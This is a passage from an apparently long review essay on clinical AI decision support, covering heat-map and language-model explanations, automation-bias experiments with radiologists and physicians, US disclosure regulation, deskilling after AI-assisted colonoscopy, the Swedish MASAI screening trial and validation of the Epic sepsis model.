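score ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁ × age + *w*₂ × heart rate + …

The explanation lists the inputs by their weight in a secondary model, a weighted sum that approximates the original model, with the largest weights first. Mishra calls such explanations the "best guesses" of the secondary model about the original one. If the weighted sum fits badly, the list doesn't accurately describe the model that produced the output.

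Both methods show what affects the score, but not whether it should. A bright patch over the hilum looks the same whether the software has picked up a tumour, an unfolded aorta or a blemish on the image. The clinician has to interpret the patch, and one who already finds the output plausible will probably interpret it favourably. Rudin and other critics consider explanations of this kind unreliable and potentially misleading. A heat map would have been little help to Dr A anyway, because heat maps usually show which parts of an image support a finding, and the software had found nothing.

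Language models can produce reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to interpret. But a model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not be what led to the diagnosis. They can still be useful, because a clinician can check whether a cited blood result is in the record and whether a cited guideline contains the advice attributed to it. This tests the case for the diagnosis, however the model arrived at it. Reasons of this kind may also be closer to what clinicians want. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite work by Marey and colleagues, who report that clinicians often want an indication of confidence, a rationale and case-specific factors more than a full account of the model's workings.

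### What explanations achieved in experiments

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps laid over the patients' chest X-rays.

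Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians working on their own were right about 73% of the time. Accurate AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, to roughly 62%, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover from this drop.

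Clinicians could have noticed from the maps that something was wrong. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, but one map for the age-biased model highlighted areas outside them, where the model had picked up signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour's interpretation is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. Some participants may also have accepted the prediction and hardly looked at the map.

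This survey used written cases and AI models that are now several years old, but heat maps have not done much better in other research. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

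The reviewers rated only eight studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias, and some of those measured opinions. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals, which show how the image would have to differ for the output to change, scored higher than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction, though more trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable.

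*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) has the same problem. Explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but the study included only cases in which the AI advice was correct. Explanations that merely made clinicians more likely to follow any advice would have produced the same result. The researchers partly recognise this when they recommend further tests with wrong advice.

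Another way to test whether clinicians use an explanation is to give them a nonsensical one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the list of features behind each recommended insulin dose, so that the contributions were matched to the wrong features. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations fit a rare but plausible patient. The physicians did not know that the explanations were faulty. The test covered only ten cases, too few to estimate how often a faulty explanation misleads a doctor, but the design could be used with any tool, including a language model that writes out its reasons.

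Heat maps may therefore make a good output slightly more useful, but a hospital should not rely on them to reveal a bad one. They seem more useful to developers, who have the time and technical knowledge to look for patterns such as the snow behind the wolves.

### When the clinician disagrees with the tool

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2021) proposed that a second human expert should help resolve disagreements between a clinician and an AI tool. The rule is easy to follow and requires no understanding of the software. It could have helped some of the 53 cancer patients in LungIMPACT whose X-rays the software flagged but the radiology report described as normal.

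The amount of work the rule creates depends on the tool. The least specific tool in Maiter's comparison would give radiologists about 2,120 false alarms among the 5,163 patients without a visible cancer, compared with 83 for the most specific. A hospital could hardly arrange a second opinion for each of the 2,120. Cano Abadía and Goisauf cite Ahmed's warning that second opinions are scarce in poorer health systems. The rule also doesn't help when the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, as Dr A and the software did.

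Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that when deciding what to believe, a clinician should let the output of a demonstrably superior tool replace her own reasons. If the tool is right more often than she is, overruling it will probably make things worse, and even a compromise between the two opinions will lower her accuracy.

Lange argues that a doctor should not set her own reasoning aside for an AI tool's output, because the tool may not have considered everything she knows. This is easy to forget when the tool has a good track record, and software does not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. If the output is unexplained, deferring to it also leaves her with no reasons at all. He proposes that the output should count as one reason among others, although often a weighty one.

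Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how this could work. Suppose a radiologist has looked at an X-ray and thinks there is a 10% chance of a tumour, which is odds of 1 to 9. She multiplies these odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) if the tool flags the X-ray, and by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity if it does not. For two invented tools, the chance of a tumour becomes:

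| Tool | After a flag | After a clear output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95% | 64% | 2% |
| Sensitivity 20%, specificity 98% | 53% | 8% |

The second tool misses most tumours, so a clear output from it should barely change her mind, but a flag is worth taking seriously. She therefore needs both figures, not just a general assurance that the tool is accurate. The calculation also assumes that the tool's errors are independent of her own. If they both tend to miss the same faint shadows, a clear output is worth even less.

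Few clinicians will do this arithmetic during a shift, and Lange offers a simpler procedure. The clinician defers to a tool with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the tool.
- There is evidence that the tool is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or tool disagrees with it.
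- She has reasons of her own that the tool plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than Lange suggests, because the clinician defers whenever no exception applies. The exceptions are still well chosen. The first would cover a patient with severe scoliosis if nobody had tested the software on such patients. The last would cover the woman on warfarin if her GP knew both that she had diarrhoea and that the dosing tool used only blood tests.

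A clinician can apply all four exceptions without understanding how the tool produces its output. She needs to know how researchers tested the tool and which data it uses, and a developer could put both on a single page.

### What developers have to disclose

American law encourages developers of some tools to provide this information. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as patients' records or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions. Its purpose must also include letting the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

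Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition and is a medical device, however clear its explanations are. The test of independent review matters mainly for tools that work from records and text. A developer can still sell a tool that fails this test, but must meet the requirements for medical devices.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance revised in January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the conditions. According to an article in the National Law Review, the developer should state the intended use and the inputs, and describe in plain language the methods, data sources, validation and known limitations. The output should also include enough about the individual patient for a clinician to review the recommendation. Most of this information concerns reliability and inputs, which a clinician needs to know about to apply Lange's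 exceptions.

Under the revision, software that gives only one recommendation may now qualify for lighter regulatory treatment, as may some risk scores, such as one that estimates the risk of a heart attack or stroke from test results and lifestyle. The FDA remains strict about urgent decisions. It holds that clinicians cannot independently review software intended for time-critical decisions, presumably because they lack the time. Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not settled which decisions are time-critical, although Cooley mentions an example of a response needed within 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance never specifically mentions AI.

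The legal test concerns whether the software is intended to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation. It does not require evidence that they do so, or that they catch errors when they do. The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment let clinicians review the model's reasoning but did not protect them from its errors.

A second American rule applied to electronic health records, but the government is withdrawing it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the rule, which required developers who included predictive tools in certified records to supply "source attributes". These were facts about a tool's design and performance that would help users judge whether it was fair, valid and effective.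 ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and developers for these attributes.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all the source-attribute requirements with effect from 28 December, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. One of ONC's reasons was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the disclosures. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to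 vet the tools themselves.

The claim that busy clinicians ignored the source attributes is plausible, although it comes from the companies that had to produce them. But a disclosure can be useful even if most clinicians never open it. One person at a hospital who reads it before the purchase could reject a bad tool or warn colleagues about its limits, and the tracing condition requires only one person with that understanding. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, though this will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural practice. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

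At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for AI tools that support clinical decisions. The standards would cover validation, transparency, explainability and "evidence attribution", which presumably means identifying the studies or guidelines behind a recommendation. The policy does not bind developers, but if they adopted such standards, a clinician who doubted a recommendation could look up the evidence for it, which she is trained to judge.

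## How often clinicians catch the machine's errors

Requiring a clinician to check every output protects patients only if the clinician catches the errors. Suppose a tool wrongly clears 10 scans that show cancer. A radiologist who would catch 80% of these cancers without the tool would miss two. If seeing the tool's "clear" result cuts her catch rate to 30%, she would miss seven.

Missing seven cancers may still be better than having no tool. A radiologist who catches 80% of cancers unaided misses 20 of the 100. With the tool, she misses the seven plus any cancers that the tool flagged correctly and she dismissed. She does worse with the tool only if she dismisses more than 13 of the 90 correct flags. The tool's value therefore depends on how often she accepts wrong outputs and how often she rejects correct ones, and researchers have found many cases of both.

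### Accepting wrong outputs

The usual way to measure automation bias is to plant errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they presented as a new AI system. For each mammogram the radiologists chose a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing the category that the system suggested. There was no such system, and the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

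| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read none of these mammograms unaided, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped them. Even so, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

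Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed at harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers rated these harmless scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only seven with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, one or two unusually cautious people could account for much of the difference.

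Dr A faced the opposite problem, because the software had marked nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of this situation by Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten mammography readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool, so a typical reader went from finding about ten of them to finding five or six. The tool's errors were real, and the drop is not much smaller than the one in the invented example.

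The tool's false alarms did not make the readers less accurate. On the 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool. On one healthy woman's mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious unaided, but only two did so with the tool, although it displayed three prompts. Those prompts had scores of 35% or lower, which may have reassured the readers. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second when the tool had missed a cancer (0.44 against 0.47), but such a small difference does not explain why they missed so many more tumours.

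Doctors also follow bad written advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations. Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

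Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice, so the difference on the altered cases was probably larger.

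Doctors may be no more credulous towards machines than towards people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. Replacing software with a confident human adviser would therefore not necessarily make doctors' judgements more independent.

### From the experiment to the clinic

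The percentages in these experiments are not rates of harm in hospitals, because the researchers made errors far more common than they usually are. The suggestion was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set contained errors. In the invented example, the tool wrongly clears only 10 of 10,000 scans. At the Nottingham readers' catch rates, a radiologist reading unaided would miss about three of those ten cancers, and one who saw "clear" would miss about six. About three patients in 10,000 would therefore miss an early diagnosis because of the tool's influence. To calculate its own figure, a hospital would need the tool's error rate among its patients and the fall in its clinicians' catch rate. Experiments can give only a rough estimate of that fall.

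This estimate could be too low. Readers who keep seeing wrong outputs may become more suspicious than a radiologist whose tool has been right for months. Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in most test sets. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the prevalence in North American breast screening at about 0.4% and notes that people miss more targets as those targets become rarer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how high prevalence affects radiologists, using a test set in which half the women had cancer.

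The estimate could also be too high. Participants know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes. A doctor with a written case cannot ask the patient another question, order a blood test or check on her the next day, and has no colleague who might notice the error. The Nottingham readers also did all their unaided reading first, so something other than the tool may have changed in the six weeks between the sessions.

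Such experiments can establish that an effect exists and which of two arrangements makes it worse. Qazi and colleagues assigned physicians to the two groups at random, so the flawed advice very likely caused the lower scores. Estimating how many patients a hospital would harm with the same language model requires data on patients.

### Rejecting correct outputs

Clinicians can also give an output too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. Depending on the round, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI tool's probability that an abnormality was present, or with both. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of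 the chest. Most such findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured performance by agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI tool alone agreed with this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. But showing the radiologists its probabilities did not improve their assessments on average. They did take the probabilities into account, since the gap between their estimates and the tool's shrank by 18%. Access to the clinical history, which the tool did not use, reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the standard by 4%.

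To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI output and to their own reading. Their best-fitting model is roughly:

new log-odds = 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the output) + 0.88 × own log-odds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an output counts for or against disease. An ideal reasoner with two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 16 should raise a radiologist's estimate of the chance of a tumour from 10% to 64%. A radiologist with the model's average weights would raise it only to about 23%.

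Underweighting wastes some of the tool's benefit, but it alone can't make a radiologist less accurate, because she still adjusts her estimate in the right direction. The harm comes from a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The tool and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so their evidence overlaps, but radiologists treat the tool's output as independent. Suppose a radiologist has examined a hazy patch and decided that it is probably harmless. The tool then gives a probability of 40% because of the same patch. She raises her estimate, although she had already taken into account most of what the output reflects.

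The results fit this explanation. The tool's probabilities helped when they were close to zero and when the radiologist was unsure. They hurt when they were in the middle of the range and when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the tool.

This finding need not contradict the experiments on planted errors, because a clinician can underweight a tool's outputs in general and still follow some wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues compared the weight radiologists gave to the tool with the weight its accuracy deserved, while Dratsch and colleagues recorded only whether radiologists ended up with the right category. The outputs also differed in form. A suggested category gives the reader a ready-made answer, while a probability leaves her to decide what to do with it.

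### AI alone, clinician alone, and both together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison for open-ended diagnosis. In the trial, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to the usual reference material. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

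GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and most of the benefit disappeared when the list was biased.

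Clinicians working with AI have done better in detection. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Both measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. With the software, the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another with 1,058. In a study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms distinguished cancer from healthy tissue more accurately with AI support, and looked longer at the areas that contained real lesions. *Artificial intelligence-radiologist combo reduces missed lung cancer diagnoses by 60%*, in Radiology Business, reports that a commercial tool performed about as well as physicians on chest X-rays,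 and that physicians and the tool together missed 60% fewer lung cancers.

Sánchez hypothesizes that the difference depends on how hard an output is to check. A doctor who sees a box around a possible polyp can look inside the box, but checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. The X-ray tool in Agarwal's experiment fits this hypothesis because it gave a probability for the whole image without showing the radiologist where to look. An experiment could test the hypothesis by giving clinicians the same output with and without a location.

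### If human review lowers accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read which X-rays. For each level of the tool's output, they compared the errors and cost of using the tool alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the output. The tool alone did best when its output strongly indicated that nothing was wrong, and radiologists did better when the output was uncertain. Radiologists who saw the output were rarely the best choice. Even when the researchers assumed that a missed diagnosis was extremely costly, the best policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those cases the radiologist would not see the output.

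If results like these hold for a tool in practice, requiring a clinician to approve every output makes some patients worse off. The clinician's signature also gives false assurance of a safeguard. The hospital could then let the tool decide the cases where it does better, withhold its output where it misleads clinicians, or reorganise the review until it helps. Some tools already decide alone. Sánchez describes a system that checks photographs of the retina without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

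People can keep control of a system without checking each case. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, control can lie with those who choose the tool, set its threshold and decide which patients it is used for, provided the system still meets the tracking and tracing conditions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would find this harder to accept, because they require clinical judgement to take priority over the output. They would have to say how many additional errors they would tolerate to keep that priority.

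The evidence for removing the clinician is still thin. The experiment measured agreement with five radiologists, who could themselves be wrong about the patient. It covered only two findings, and a doctor has to decide more than whether a shadow is present. A tool that beats clinicians in a trial may also get worse after it is installed, so somebody would have to keep checking it even if nobody reviewed each case.

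### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and software can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists ordinarily read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading.

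In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Mammograms with high scores went to two radiologists and the others to one. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial was based. A radiologist therefore still looked at every mammogram, and the software mainly determined which ones got a second reader.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, which cover interval cancers, the cancers that doctors diagnose between a normal mammogram and the next screening round. Sánchez reports them together with the earlier results on detection:

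| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The trial was designed to show, and did show, that AI-supported screening does not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. The AI group had fewer, but the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), acknowledge that the trial was too small to show that AI-supported screening reduces them. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48).

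Automation bias was a danger in this arrangement because, if the software gave a cancer a low score, the mammogram went to a single radiologist, who had no mark to guide her and no colleague to catch her mistake. If radiologists had often been misled this way, and nothing else had made up for it, interval cancers should have increased. They did not, and the programme found more cancers, though some radiologists may well have missed tumours they would have found unaided.

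The value of finding the additional cancers is less certain. Per 10,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers, but only about two fewer appeared before the next round. Most of the other 12 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, the kind doctors most hope to find early. But MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. It also tested only one system, in one country with a well-organised screening programme.

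### Losing the ability to check

A clinician can catch a tool's errors only if she could do the task without it, and relying on the tool might erode that ability. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss of skill at four centres in Poland that had introduced polyp-detecting software. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

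Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, most obviously the mix of patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that being 60 or over was associated with much higher odds of having an adenoma found (odds ratio 3.6), so a somewhat younger group of patients could have lowered the rate considerably. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds (odds ratio 0.69). But they could not adjust for every difference. For example, once a clinic has the software, doctors may choose not to use it for patients they expect to be straightforward.

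Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), sees several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Three months is a short time to lose a skill that takes years to acquire. If the fall is real, the doctors may have become less attentive without the software rather than less able, and attention could return quickly. A more decisive study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without the software for a year, then have all of them work without it.

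Even if the software did cause the fall, patients could still benefit overall, because the two randomised trials found gains of about 9 and 14 percentage points when the software was on. With the smaller gain and a loss of six points when it is off, a clinic would have a net gain if it used the software in more than two in five colonoscopies. The loss would matter most when the software is unavailable, and when it misses a polyp that the doctor would once have found.

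### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common suggestion is that clinicians should form their own opinion before they see the AI's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers altered 30% of an AI tool's suggestions on 200 mammograms and found that six breast radiologists often followed the altered suggestions. The researchers recommend an unaided first reading and a written record of it, but they did not test this. Agarwal and colleagues used this order in one part of their experiment, in which 35 radiologists assessed each patient without AI before seeing the output. They found no sign that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. By contrast, the neurosurgeons in the heat-map experiment, who also read each scan unaided first, improved once they saw the prediction.

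Reading a case before seeing the machine's answer probably doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the clinician must still decide how far to change their opinion. But if the hospital records the clinician's opinion before and after they see that answer, it can measure how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one.

The results of training have been disappointing so far, although nobody has tested it properly. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all completed a 20-hour course that included critically evaluating AI output, and flawed advice still misled them. But the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. Agarwal's radiologists received instructions, figures on the tool's accuracy and 50 worked examples, and most still used it badly. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding by Martin (2026) that radiologists who judged their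 own accuracy more realistically gained more from AI assistance. This suggests that training should show clinicians their own errors as well as the tool's, and a future trial could easily include this.

There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, describes a successor to Qazi's trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those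 who didn't, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to notice. A language model's real mistakes are harder to notice because models trained on similar text may share them. If three models agreed on a wrong diagnosis, the light would be green, and physicians would have even more reason to accept the error. Showing clinicians a number is not enough either, since Agarwal's radiologists saw a probability for every finding and performed worse when it expressed the most uncertainty. A traffic light may work better because it signals when to look again, and the doctor doesn't have to combine two probabilities.

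The Nottingham researchers advise developers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers in their study often dismissed false alarms. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. Lowering the alarm threshold would increase the number of prompts, so following the advice requires a better algorithm. The advice also may not suit less experienced staff, because inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study readily accepted false marks.

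Finally, a hospital can add a second reader. MASAI is the best test of this, and its success shows that a programme need not give every scan two readers. But it assigned the second reader to mammograms with high scores, where the main danger is that a radiologist dismisses a correct flag. A second reader can catch cancers in scans that the software clears only by reading those scans, preferably without seeing the software's output. In the invented example, a second radiologist with a catch rate of 80% would have to read nearly 10,000 scans to find five or six of the seven cancers that her colleague had missed.

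Reading only a sample of the cleared scans would take less work but would reveal little, because only about one in a thousand of them shows cancer. To learn how many cancers the software and the radiologist both miss, a hospital therefore has to follow its patients and count the cancers that appear later, as the Swedish researchers did.

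## How hospitals and insurers supervise the AI they use

An institution follows its patients to count missed cancers. It also decides which tool its clinicians get, how often the tool raises an alarm, how much time clinicians have to respond, and when to stop using the tool. Some of the best evidence on how well institutions do this comes from a hospital tool that predicts sepsis and from lawsuits against two American insurers.

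### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health records company Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the Epic sepsis model in 2021, based on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis. Many of the correct alarms were also of little use, since only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites the 33% and 12% figures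 as a reason to test the model in other hospitals.

One likely reason for these results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alarm triggered by her order comes too late to help her.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). They measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background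 on the same patients.

This is a partial success for outside testing. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Choosing a tool and testing it on local patients

Many hospitals buy a tool because it comes with their record system, which is convenient. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 74% of those using predictive AI had at least some of it from the company that supplied their health record. The selection process fails if nobody compares the tool with its competitors, or asks whether the developer tested it on anyone else's patients.

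A developer's own test is not enough, because a buyer cannot know in advance whether its results will hold up. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, but the Michigan test found 0.63. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, which is close to what the independent researchers found.

A local test can also fail by leaving out the patients who matter most. The new version gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a visit if the result of a routine blood count is not yet available. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to discard those scores, which excluded every patient who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining patients with sepsis catches only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. A hospital that reads the 60% figure without asking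 about exclusions will expect too much of the tool.

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, in which 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test. Patients at poorer hospitals that buy ready-made models are therefore less likely to benefit from local testing.

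These percentages are based on hospitals' own survey answers and do not show how good the tests were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a more demanding measure, which uses separate questions about accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation, and counts a hospital only if it checks most or all of its tools. But those questions concern predictive AI, so a hospital could score well on the survey without checking any notes written by generative AI against what the patient said. The share of hospitals using generative AI grew from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues, and 73% of hospitals now use it to write up consultations.

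### Setting the threshold

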